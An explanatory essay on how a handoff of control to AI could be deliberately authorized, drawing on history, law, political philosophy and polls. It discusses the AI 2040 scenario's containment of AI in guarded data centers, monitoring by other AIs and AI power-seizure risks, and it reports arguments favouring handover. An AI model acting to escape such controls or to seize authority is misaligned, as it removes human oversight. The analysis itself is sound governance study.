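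The same reader suggested talking instead about how much oversight people have, how well designed the checks and balances are, and whether one AI or many competing AIs hold power. These are better measures of how far control has passed to AI, but they wouldn't distinguish a country that voted for weak oversight from one that ended up with it without choosing to.

### A central bank and a royal veto

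Britain's transfer of interest-rate decisions to the Bank of England is a clear example of a deliberate handoff, although the power went to people rather than AI. On May 6, 1997, five days after a general election, the new finance minister, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank would set interest rates, which the government had set until then. The Bank of England Act, which came into force in June 1998, gave the Bank the job of keeping prices stable and, subject to that, supporting the government's economic policy. The government kept the right to define price stability, which it does by setting an inflation target. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can also give the Bank orders on monetary policy if the public interest requires it, but an order lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days.

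Brown and Parliament knew what they were giving up when they let the Bank of England set interest rates, since governments had used rates for decades and other countries already had independent central banks. Parliament could have voted the bill down. The Bank's new committee began setting rates in June 1997, a year before the Act took effect, but during that year Brown still had the legal power to set them and could have taken the job back, so Parliament's vote still decided whether the transfer would become law.

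No law ever abolished the British monarch's right to veto bills, but the veto fell out of use. In March 1708, with a French fleet on its way to support a rising in Scotland, Queen Anne refused her assent to a bill for a Scottish militia, which her ministers feared might turn against her. No monarch has refused assent to a bill passed by Parliament since. Kings and queens kept approving bills until people came to regard approval as automatic.

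None of the four tests identifies a moment at which the monarchy gave up its veto. No one asked Anne whether her successors should keep it, and she could not have known that she was the last to use it. Historians can't date the loss of the power, though they know the day it was last used. As late as 1914, two centuries after Anne's veto, George V seriously considered vetoing a bill on Irish home rule. Parliament could take a royal power away openly when it wanted to. In the Bill of Rights of 1689, it declared that monarchs could not suspend laws without its consent, but it did not remove the veto.

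The lapse of the monarch's veto worked out well for British democracy, and few people would now want a monarch to use it. A human right to overrule AI could lapse in the same way. A minister might keep the legal power to reject a budget drafted by an AI system, go twenty years without using it, and then find that every official, bank and newspaper treats a rejection as a constitutional crisis.

The Treasury's power to override the Bank could lapse through disuse, as the veto did. The Treasury didn't use it in the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic of 2020, and a power that no one uses in such emergencies may come to look unusable. Unlike the veto, the override is protected by a written procedure that sets out when the Treasury may use it and what Parliament must then do. But if it did lapse, the Bank would have more independence than Parliament voted for in 1998. Parliament chose a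 transfer it could interrupt, and that transfer would have become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

AI companies have tried to deal with gradual change by writing thresholds into their safety policies in advance. Anthropic has one for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended stock market filing on November 10, 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

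In the announcement, Anthropic answered whether AI was speeding up its research enough, or soon would be. That is a question of fact and forecast, and Anthropic did not go on to answer whether AI should do so much of the research. Readers may still naturally take the announcement for a decision point, because it has a date, an author and a published text, and it comes before the models that the company expects.

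At a real decision point, answering no keeps control where it is. Anthropic's threshold question does not meet this test. If the company had found that it was still below the threshold, Claude would have gone on writing the company's code, probably with fewer precautions. A no would have meant that the transfer had not gone far, and the company would have been free to continue.

Declaring that a threshold has been crossed can still lead to a decision, depending on what the policy then requires. If the policy requires only a report or better security, people have decided only on those measures. If it requires work to stop until a named group approves the next stage, that group has to make a decision that might otherwise never have come up. The most important feature of a threshold is therefore what happens if no one acts once it is reached. If work continues by default, a busy or divided company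 can pass any number of thresholds without deciding whether to continue.

People might also make the real decision when they adopt the threshold. A board could resolve today that an AI system will take over the company's research as soon as it passes certain tests. When a system passes, the announcement carries out that resolution. The board would have decided well before the transfer, but it might know very little about the system it had promised to trust, which could be several generations away.

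It is hard to know what people would give up in a handoff to AI while there is still time to decide on it. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, change has become difficult and expensive. A sensible way to handle this is to decide twice, once when setting the threshold and again on reaching it, with work paused there until the second decision is made. A company can rewrite its own threshold under pressure, but a limit agreed among several developers would be harder for any one of them to change.

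### The handover in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and five colleagues released in July 2026, is the most detailed published account of a deliberate handoff. It is a companion to *AI 2027* and describes what they think governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They put nearly all advanced chips in data centers that each side can inspect, and they raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and put billions of copies to work on alignment and other problems.

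In the scenario, the handover comes around 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the handover in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking for himself. Once people are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, they give the systems what he calls the sovereignty layer of government and keep the policy layer. An American president or Chinese leader would still make the day-to-day decisions. But if one of them attempted a coup or tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. The handover is meant to remove dangers that come from people, such as nuclear war or one side cheating on the agreement.

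The handover in this scenario is much closer to a decision point than Anthropic's announcement, because it is a separate step and the AI systems stay where they are by default until then. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centers, and the network connections are so slow that a system would need decades to copy itself out. Other companies' AI systems watch everything each system does and report anything suspicious to people. If these measures work, the governments could still refuse the handover in 2040 and keep control.

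In the scenario, people would be deciding whether to hand over power after years of heavy reliance on AI. By then AI systems can do most white-collar jobs, and voters and politicians use AI forecasters to judge which policies will go well. One reader of the scenario doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after a decade with millions of human-level AI systems. The guarded data centers address the fear that AI would seize power in the meantime, but they do less about the possibility that people would ask AI systems whether to trust AI systems, and follow the advice.

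Another problem is that people have little time to understand the question. In the scenario, alignment has become a science by 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they hand control to them in 2040. A critic the project paid to find weaknesses called this extremely abrupt. He argued that even if the experts were confident, most ordinary people could not understand and consent to the change so quickly. He had advised the project to remove all the dates after the agreement, because the pace should depend on things like how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for.

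It is also unclear how much people would be approving. In Alexander's scenario, the AI systems start building superintelligence soon after the handover, but he writes that this is only to keep the story moving. If they said they needed until 2100 to be sure of doing it safely, he thinks people should let them wait. A vote to put AI in charge of nuclear missiles would then also hand over the timing of what may be the most important technical project in history. Voters could reasonably see these as separate questions, and they would need to hear about both to pass the test of knowing what they were giving up.

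The AI Futures Project describes the adoption of its plan as a recommendation and the effects of adoption as predictions. The handover does not fit clearly into either category. The project could be advising future governments to agree to it, or only predicting that they will, which is compatible with their having little choice. Alexander's summary says that "we" hand over the sovereignty layer, but does not specify whether an electorate, two governments or a committee of regulators would decide.

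### Approval after the fact

If control has already drifted to AI, people might try to make the transfer a chosen one by approving it later. A legislature that discovered how much its ministries had delegated to AI could debate the arrangement and vote to accept it. Whether that works depends partly on who has the authority to ratify the transfer, but even a vote by the right body may not count as ratification.

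This problem is an old one in the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. Suppose an assistant buys a building in her employer's name without permission. If the employer later approves, or ratifies, the purchase, the law treats it as if he had authorized it from the start. But under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, a ratification doesn't bind someone who was unaware that he didn't know the material facts. If the employer thought he was approving a one-year lease, his approval doesn't bind him to the purchase.

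When delegation accumulates, the most important material fact is the total. A minister who approved each year's delegations after the fact, from a report covering only that year, would after ten years have ratified ten small transfers without considering the large one they add up to. Under the law of ratification, a person also can't accept the welcome parts of a transaction and reject the rest. A legislature that welcomed the faster permits but never considered the loss of its own statisticians would not have approved the whole transfer.

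The legal rule is more lenient in one respect than the test for a decision point. An employer who approves something knowing that he lacks the facts has taken the risk and may be bound by his approval. Under this rule, a parliament could ratify a transfer it admitted it didn't understand. This makes sense for contracts, where a court has to decide which party should bear a loss and the seller may have relied on the employer's approval. But a vote like that would show only that the members of parliament chose to stop asking about the transfer, which doesn't help establish that they chose what they got.

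Approval is also hard to judge when no one can undo what was done, and courts have faced a similar problem. In a case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1900, repairers in Australia had done more work on a ship, the *Liddesdale*, than its owner had authorized. The owner took the ship back and sold it, and the repairers argued that he had accepted the extra work by doing so. The court disagreed, because the owner could not return the repairs and did not have to abandon his ship to avoid approving them.

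People who live under AI systems they can no longer remove would be in the owner's position. Their use of hospitals and courts run by the systems would not be evidence of consent. A referendum would hardly be better evidence, because the systems would stay in place whichever side won. A large yes vote might show that people liked the arrangement, which could matter a good deal in judging it, but it would not show that they had chosen it.

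Ratification works best when the transfer is still reversible. Suppose the legislature learns after ten years that an AI system makes 161 of the ministry's 200 kinds of decision. Independent auditors explain what those decisions are, and the ministry has kept enough trained staff to take them all back within a month. If the legislature then votes to keep the system, it has considered the right question, knows what it is giving up, and could have voted no. The vote also comes before the period it governs, so the arrangement is a deliberate handoff from that day on. A court might apply the approval retroactively because that is a convenient way to settle who owes what, but this wouldn't change the fact that no one chose the first ten years.

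## Who could authorize a handoff

Whether an approval can authorize a handoff depends on who gives it and on whose behalf. A legislature has a claim to decide whether one of its ministries keeps an AI system, because it set up the ministry and could abolish it. That claim would be weaker if the system were going to determine the future of people in other countries. The company that sells the system would have no claim to decide on the ministry's behalf.

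The leaders of AI companies have said little about who could authorize a handoff. According to Castro, Amodei wrote in his November reply that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Mowshowitz complains that most of these leaders speak only vaguely of "doing something democratic". A vote in Congress, a treaty and a worldwide referendum could all be called democratic, but each would give the decision to different people.

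### Authors and actors

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes explained how one person's act can count as another's. He called someone who acts in another's name an actor, and the person who owns the act its author. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor has it when the person who holds that right commissions him to use it. Suppose a merchant tells an agent to buy a ship for up to £1,000. If the agent agrees to pay £900, the merchant owes the money as if he had signed himself, but he owes nothing if the agent agrees to pay £5,000, because an actor's promises bind the author as far as the commission goes, "but no further".

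On this account, people authorize a handoff only if they empower someone to give their decisions away. For example, a board empowered to run a hospital may not be empowered to let an AI system run it forever.

Hobbes also distinguished acting for someone from having that person's authority. An overseer can act for a bridge, but the bridge can't commission him, so his authority has to come from whoever owns or governs it. A guardian can act for a child, but the child authorizes those acts only by growing up and judging them reasonable. Many people who work on AI say they act for humanity or for future generations. They may do it well, but unless humanity has commissioned them, they are like an overseer whom no owner has appointed. Future generations can't commission anyone yet, and they will be able to judge a handoff only once they are already living with its results.

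A crowd poses a special problem because it has no single will. Hobbes thought it became one person only when one man or one assembly represented it, with the consent of each member "in particular". If the representative is an assembly, its majority then speaks for the whole. Majority rule therefore can't create the assembly's authority, because people must already have agreed to let the assembly represent them. Hardly anyone has expressly agreed to let their own government represent them, so later writers appealed to tacit consent.

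### Making laws and making legislators

Hobbes thought people could give a ruler unlimited authority. John Locke disagreed, and in section 141 of the *Second Treatise* (1689) he set a limit that seems to apply directly to AI. He argued that a legislature cannot transfer the power of making laws to anyone else, because that power belongs to the people. They lend their chosen lawmakers a power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so the lawmakers have no authority to appoint a replacement.

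In 1799, the lawyer and politician William Plunket used this argument against a real transfer. He told the Irish House of Commons that its members had been elected to make laws, not legislatures, and had no right to merge their parliament into Britain's. The members voted for the union the next year anyway, and their parliament ceased to exist on January 1, 1801. Courts enforced the new parliament's laws in Ireland for more than a century. A transfer can therefore take effect even if it breaks Locke's limit, which concerns what a legislature may rightfully do.

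If Locke was right, a parliament may not pass an act giving an AI system's rules the force of law from then on. It may let AI systems run the offices that apply the laws, or draft bills for its members to vote on. The Bank of England's power over interest rates is probably permitted too, since Parliament wrote the law that defines the Bank's job.

The line has become blurry because modern legislatures let agencies write detailed regulations that bind people much as laws do. American courts accept this if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Supreme Court struck down two such grants of power in 1935 and then none for at least ninety years. Under a standard this lenient, Congress could let AI systems write a large share of the rules people live under, one agency at a time, without a court finding that it had transferred the power to make laws.

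In Section 141, Locke also held that "the People alone" can appoint the form of government, so a people could presumably appoint an AI lawmaker openly if they did it themselves. But he argued that no one can transfer more power than he has, and that no one has arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's, so even a unanimous people can't confer it. An AI government that ruled by published laws, for the public good, with a judge to whom people could appeal, might pass this test. Telling an AI "please arrange the world as you see fit", a version of handover that Teslo quotes from Scott Alexander, would fail it.

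Supporters of that version could reply that Locke feared kings because power corrupts people, while a fully aligned AI is by definition one that power doesn't corrupt. Locke had considered a similar argument. In early societies, he wrote, people sometimes let one good man rule with no safeguard except their confidence in his "Uprightness and Wisdom", and this went well until he had successors "of another Stamp". An AI system's successor may arrive within a few months, so people would have to trust both the system and its choice of successor.

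Of his two limits, the one on legislatures is more secure. The claim that people can't give away arbitrary power over themselves rests on his view of natural law, which he took to be the will of God, and many people don't share that view. The limit on legislatures follows from the ordinary rule that someone hired to do a job can't pass it on without the employer's permission, though a constitution could grant that permission in advance.

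### What a company can decide

AI companies will probably be the first to face the question of who could authorize a handoff, because they already give their models much of the work of building the next ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes who would decide at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

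*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October, so eleven people choose the whole board as long as the founders agree. According to the filing, people who buy ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

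Even within the company, it isn't clear who would make the final decision on a handoff. The trust can replace most of the directors, but Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

Whoever prevails can bind the company, its staff, and investors who bought shares knowing the terms, and can let Claude run the company's research or payroll. But they can't bind the users, workers in other industries, and foreign governments whose prospects depend on what the research produces. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. That duty, like a guardian's, doesn't give those people a say in the decision. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders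 with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a company that builds a superintelligence might become something like a world government. The company has to decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious choice is to give its own governing board the final say. If AI systems soon did more than 99% of the economy's work, whoever directed them would direct nearly everything. The board could give the power back, but that would also be its decision. The essay's scenario depends on rapid and sustained AI progress. Slower progress would give governments time to step in.

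In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects that AI companies consult the public about the wrong thing. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers, and no one asked them whether to build such systems at all. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into those principles, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislatures are so slow. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) likewise accuses the companies of acting without people's consent.

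Companies don't normally need a public mandate to build something, such as a better tractor. The complaint that AI companies lack one is more serious because of the scale of what they say they are building. The law mostly allows them to build it, but legal permission doesn't authorize them to act on other people's behalf.

If any one of several companies could hand over control on its own, having more companies makes a mistaken handoff more likely, even if each is careful, because the one with the most optimistic judgment decides the outcome. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose a handoff would be a mistake, and each of ten companies, after studying the question, has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about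 a 40% chance that at least one hands over control. With twenty companies, that chance rises to about 64%.

The 40% figure assumes independent errors. Developers who share evidence and methods will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always erred together, the chance would drop back to 5%. Requiring all ten to agree would help much more, making a wrong handover almost impossible. But if a handover were right and each developer had a 95% chance of recognizing that, at least one would still veto it about 40% of the time. Hobbes warned that an assembly in which every member has a veto often becomes "a mute person". If the developers judged independently, requiring six of the ten to agree would keep the chance of either error below one in ten thousand. They would then judge much better as a group, but no one else would have authorized them to decide.

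### Governments and coalitions

A national government can bind people who disagree with it, which no company can do. That makes it the natural body to authorize handing over its own functions, within the limits its constitution sets. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running it, so formal authority stayed with someone voters could remove.

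Foreigners and people not yet born have no say in what a government authorizes. If the United States let an AI system decide when to launch nuclear missiles, the people living near the targets would have had no say in that choice, though they have none when a president decides either. Later generations could at least get a say if the authorization expired. The Forethought essay quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. On Jefferson's view, each generation living under a handoff would have to authorize it again.

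In a September CBS interview that Lovely quotes, Amodei worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He favored some kind of oversight by "a combination of democratically elected governments", which he called "the work of years". The Forethought essay also argues that a multilateral project would be better, even one with only the United States and a handful of allies, because a country in sole control of superintelligence might turn autocratic.

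These are good reasons to divide power, but they don't show that the coalition could speak for people outside it. A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States and China, whose agreement leads to the handover in *AI 2040*, have a little over a fifth of the world's people. A coalition of democracies would leave out China, which has about a sixth. The coalition would also inherit the limits on each member's authority. If Locke was right that a legislature can't give away its lawmaking power, a group of legislatures can't do so by treaty either.

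Coalitions can grow, however. The Forethought essay describes how countries founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. Other countries joined the United States more readily because the first terms were temporary. A small group could similarly start a limited handoff and ask a larger group to approve anything permanent.

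### Referendums and polls

A referendum would come closest to what Locke required, because the people would appoint the new form of government themselves. It would bind the voters who lost, provided they accepted the procedure, but it would leave out children and everyone abroad.

Lovely asks whether any public would let AI systems build their own successors if the question went to "a citizens assembly or a Brexit-scale referendum". The 2016 Brexit referendum had a clear result but left much undecided. In that vote, 51.9% of voters, about 37% of the registered electorate, chose to leave the European Union. The ballot paper did not describe the terms of leaving, and Parliament fought over them for more than three years. A majority for a handoff to AI would settle even less unless the question specified which system would take over, which powers it would get, and who could stop it.

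A citizens' assembly could handle those details better, since its members are chosen by lot and given time to study a question. But it cannot bind the rest of the population. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, but the ban remained until voters approved an amendment the next year.

Opinion polls suggest that a referendum on handing control to AI would fail in the United States today. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies regard as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, November 28, 2026) reports the results. In Teslo's paraphrase of the questions, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72% opposed legal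 rights for AI.

About eight in ten American adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to a poll released on October 8 by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

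The results depend a good deal on the wording. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Imagining the push of a button may make stopping sound easier than it would be. "Human control" is also vague enough that Amodei and his critics could all support it. Someone might want it and still be glad to let an AI system direct air traffic.

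A poll would not authorize a handoff to AI, even if it were perfectly worded and 80% of respondents said they wanted AI to govern. The 2,000 people Blue Rose surveyed are statistically similar to other Americans, but other Americans did not choose them to decide for everyone. They answered for themselves, they were not asked about a specific proposal, and no one had committed to act on the result.

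The polls are still evidence against anyone who hands over control and claims that the public would have agreed. The people closest to the decision seem to see it differently from the public. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with more support inside the companies. This is one observer's impression, not a survey. But if it is even roughly right, AI researchers could approve a handoff among themselves that most of the people affected would have voted down.

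### Humanity as a whole

If AI systems were to decide humanity's future, it seems that humanity itself should authorize this, but it has no collective way of deciding. Chin and colleagues allow that a group can set goals and be in control if it has some collective way of choosing those goals, but they count a group that can't "come together" to choose as completely unable to set them. Humanity has shared interests, such as not going extinct, but it is still what Hobbes called a multitude, with no constitution that establishes who may speak for it or what would count as its consent.

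The United Nations comes closest to having the authority to approve a handoff, but it falls well short. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with over 1.4 billion, and most Assembly resolutions aren't binding. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can block it. Many of the governments in both bodies have never faced a free election.

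Worldwide bodies also find it hard to carry out their decisions. In 1996, laboratories in the United States and Russia held the last stocks of smallpox virus. That year the World Health Assembly, in which nearly every country has a vote, recommended destroying them in June 1999. It then repeatedly postponed the date, and the laboratories still had the virus more than twenty years later.

A transfer of control over humanity's future could be deliberate without everyone's consent. Hobbes wanted the consent of every individual, which no state has ever had, yet people still distinguish elected governments from those that took power in coups. If nearly every country ratified a handoff, after referendums in those that could hold fair ones, it would have far more authority than if two governments or a company's board approved it, although some people would never have had a say. Until such a process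 exists, a body can hand off only the decisions that are its own to make, and the largest handoffs will go beyond what any existing body can authorize.

### When the votes contradict each other

Giving the right body the decision doesn't guarantee that it will reach one. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed this in 2002, building on a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a committee of three has to decide on a handoff. All three agree that they should hand over if the AI is trustworthy and no safer course is open, and otherwise should not. They vote like this:

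| Member | The AI is trustworthy | No safer course is open | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A committee can reach inconsistent conclusions even when each member is consistent. Suppose all three members of a committee agree that a handover is justified if the AI is trustworthy and no safer course is open. The committee could still decide, by two votes to one on each question, that the AI is trustworthy, that no safer course is open, and that it should not hand over. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

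The committee's decision then depends on what it votes on. If it votes on each condition and draws the conclusion from the results, it approves the handoff, but if it votes directly on the handoff, it refuses. Whoever sets the procedure could therefore determine the outcome without changing anyone's mind. If a third condition is added, such as public support for the handoff, and each member rejects a different one, every condition passes two to one. A committee that votes on the conditions would then approve a handoff that every member opposes.

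If three members each decide the two original questions by coin toss, the contradiction arises about 9% of the time. In a very large assembly, it arises about 25% of the time. It is less common when members share evidence. But List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can rule it out entirely if the rule accepts any consistent set of opinions and treats all members alike and all questions alike.

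The danger is greatest when the votes are months apart. A board might certify in January that an AI system is trustworthy and find in April that there is no safer course. Its staff could then carry out the handoff in May, treating it as the obvious consequence and never putting it to a vote. The minutes would show a majority for every step of the reasoning, though most of the board would have voted against the handoff. A body can protect itself by deciding in advance that only a vote on the handoff itself will count. That rule has a drawback too, because Ann, Ben and Cara would refuse the handoff without being able, as a group, to give consistent reasons.

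### Electing an AI

Voters might also elect an AI system to represent them. On a Forethought podcast, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discussed elected AI representatives, including a "President Claude", as one political form a handoff could take. Adelstein thinks handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future.

An election has advantages as a way to authorize a handoff. It gives voters a clear decision point and gives the winner limited authority for a limited term. Something close to this happened in 2024, when Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot named VIC make all his decisions. He got about 3% of the vote. Had he won, it would have been a decision handoff behind a human officeholder, but voters would have known about it and chosen it.

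Electing the AI itself as president of the United States would require a constitutional amendment, which 38 of the 50 states would have to ratify. Voters would also need to know what they were electing. A human candidate stays the same person after the election, but a company can retrain a model or change its instructions overnight. If Anthropic could alter Claude in the middle of its term as president, voters would have given Anthropic much of the power of the office. Hobbes held that an actor who exceeds the authority he was given must answer for it himself, but an AI system has no property to seize and may not mind losing office, so someone else would have to be liable for what it did.

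Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed a more radical argument. If AI systems turn out to be minds that deserve political rights and come to vastly outnumber people, a government elected only by humans would exclude most of the population. Consistent democratic principles might then favor a handoff, because it would leave fewer minds without a vote. On this view, people who refused to hand over power would be the ones ruling without consent.

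The case for giving AI systems a vote depends on their having interests of the kind that entitle someone to vote, and no one knows how to establish whether they do. It is also unclear whether a million copies of one model, which might all vote the same way, should have a million votes or one. If each copy had a vote, a company could win an election by starting up more copies beforehand.

Someone would also have to decide whether to admit the new voters. An electorate can't vote on who belongs to it without first assuming who does, and the result may depend on that assumption. When countries extended the vote to women, legislatures and electorates made up mostly or entirely of men approved the change, and few people now think those decisions lacked authority. Existing human voters could admit AI systems in the same way, but they would have to agree to become a minority.

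## Real alternatives and the power to take control back

A body can have full authority to decide on a handoff and still have only one tolerable option. Suppose an island of 30,000 people has a single hospital. Its older doctors retire, and its younger ones leave for better pay on the mainland. The medical school that used to send graduates closes its program. The company that makes the hospital's advisory software stops supporting it and now sells only a system that makes the treatment decisions itself. The island's elected health board can buy that system or close the hospital. It votes to buy the system because closing the hospital would leave patients four hours by boat from an emergency room.

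The islanders had elected the board to run the hospital, and its members understood the terms and answered a clear question in time. Whether they chose the handoff depends on whether a decision made with such limited options counts as a choice, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three accounts of a narrow choice

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether a choice is voluntary depends on what limited the options. If nature limited them, the choice is voluntary, so someone who walks to the next town does so voluntarily even if he would rather fly there unaided. If other people limited them, the choice is still voluntary as long as those people had a right to act as they did.

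Nozick's example is a group of 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry, and who all rank the opposite sex in the same order. The most desirable woman and man marry each other. The next two would each have preferred one of the first pair, but they marry each other, and so on down the list. The last two can only marry each other or stay single. He held that they marry voluntarily, because everyone above them only exercised the right to choose a spouse. He said the same of a worker who must take a job or starve, provided everyone else acted within their rights.

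By this test, the island's board chose voluntarily, because doctors have a right to retire or move, a school has a right to close a program, and a company has a right to stop selling a product. But if the company had used fraud to ruin a competitor that sold advisory software, the board's vote would count as non-voluntary, even though its members had never heard of the fraud and it made no difference to how the decision looked to them. Nozick's test also gives odd results when people use their rights to confine someone. It implies that a burglar stays in his cell voluntarily if the court was entitled to jail him.

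In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti found "fatal mistakes" in Nozick's definition and objected to building rights into the meaning of voluntary choice. Whether the board had a choice does not depend on whether anyone wronged it, so a handoff can be unchosen even if no one did anything wrong.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz considered what people need in order to be part authors of their own lives. Burra explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (2016) that Raz thought they need certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz gave two examples of people without adequate options. A man trapped in a pit has enough to eat, but can decide only such things as when to sleep. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, and she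 can think of nothing except staying alive.

An adequate range therefore has to include choices with lasting consequences as well as trivial ones. It has to let people use the capacities they have a natural drive to use, such as movement and imagination. The need to protect the life they already have must not dominate their choices. If a gangster threatens to break a pianist's fingers, her options are inadequate even if she could live well without playing.

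The board fails Raz's test because its only alternative would end life on the island as most residents know it. The doctors' right to leave doesn't change that. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall supposes that the man in the pit fell in through bad luck, with no one interfering, and thinks he still can't lead his life on his own terms.

The pit also resembles what might come after a large handoff. People living in comfort under AI systems might choose freely among thousands of films, meals and holidays but have no say in anything that would matter to their grandchildren. Raz's test could therefore count against a handoff because of the options people have afterward, even if they had many good ones when they agreed to it. The test's weakness is that no one has settled how many options are enough. Wall says it is challenging to specify exactly what makes a range adequate. Raz was also describing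 a whole life rather than a single vote.

Olsaretti holds that a choice is non-voluntary if someone makes it because they believe the alternatives are unacceptable. The standard for what is unacceptable is objective, so a man who refuses to drink anything but champagne can't claim he was forced to drink it. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, recounts Olsaretti's two main examples. Daisy wants to leave her city, but it is surrounded by desert and she knows she would die on the way. She is free to go because no one is stopping her, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy isn't free to leave her city because an impenetrable wire fence encloses it. She stays voluntarily, because she is happy there and the fence is not one of her reasons for staying.

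For Olsaretti, then, whether the choice was voluntary depends on why the board voted as it did. It was non-voluntary if the members bought the system because they couldn't let the hospital close, and voluntary if they would have bought it even with a full staff of doctors, because patients do better with it. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, draws the same distinction for someone whose only alternative to a job is starvation. That person works there voluntarily if they would still want the job with other acceptable ones on offer. Meeting minutes seldom settle this, because they record votes more often than reasons. It would help to ask each member, before the vote, what they would do if ten doctors offered to come.

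The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that in Olsaretti's scheme people can be forced without anyone forcing them. This is awkward for a theory of who owes compensation to whom, but useful for judging handoffs, because control can drift to AI without anyone being at fault. A test that required a culprit would miss the most common cases.

Bornschein raises a more practical difficulty. If choices made for lack of an acceptable alternative don't bind anyone, very poor people can't make enforceable contracts, and fewer people will lend to them or trade with them. The island could have the same problem, since a company might refuse to sell to hospitals if their desperation made their contracts void. The sensible conclusion is that the board owes the company its money, but no one should cite the contract as evidence that the islanders wanted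 AI to decide on their treatment.

The seller's terms matter too. Bornschein retells an exchange between Olsaretti and the philosopher Gordon Barnes about a traveler lost in a desert. A guide who lets the traveler follow him out has done nothing wrong, although the traveler has no alternative. Olsaretti replied that a guide who demands ten years' work at subsistence wages is contributing to a forced choice. A company that gave the island the right to cancel each year would be like the first guide, while one that used the hospital's plight to obtain permanent control would be more like the second.

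### How bad the alternative has to be

Olsaretti's account needs a limit on which alternatives count as unacceptable, or nearly anyone who hands over control could claim to have been forced. Colburn proposes counting only serious harm, meaning a loss too great to reasonably expect someone to bear. The harm can fall on the person choosing or on people whose welfare she treats as her own, so a conscientious board can count harm to its patients.

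He adds that an option counts as unacceptable only on its own merits, not because another option is so much better that turning it down would be irrational. If an AI system offered to double a prosperous country's income in return for control of its economy, refusing would leave people where they were, so accepting would be voluntary. This reasoning is harder to apply if the offer is a cure for cancer. Someone with a fatal tumor might well find refusal unbearable, while most of the electorate would only go without a protection they had never had.

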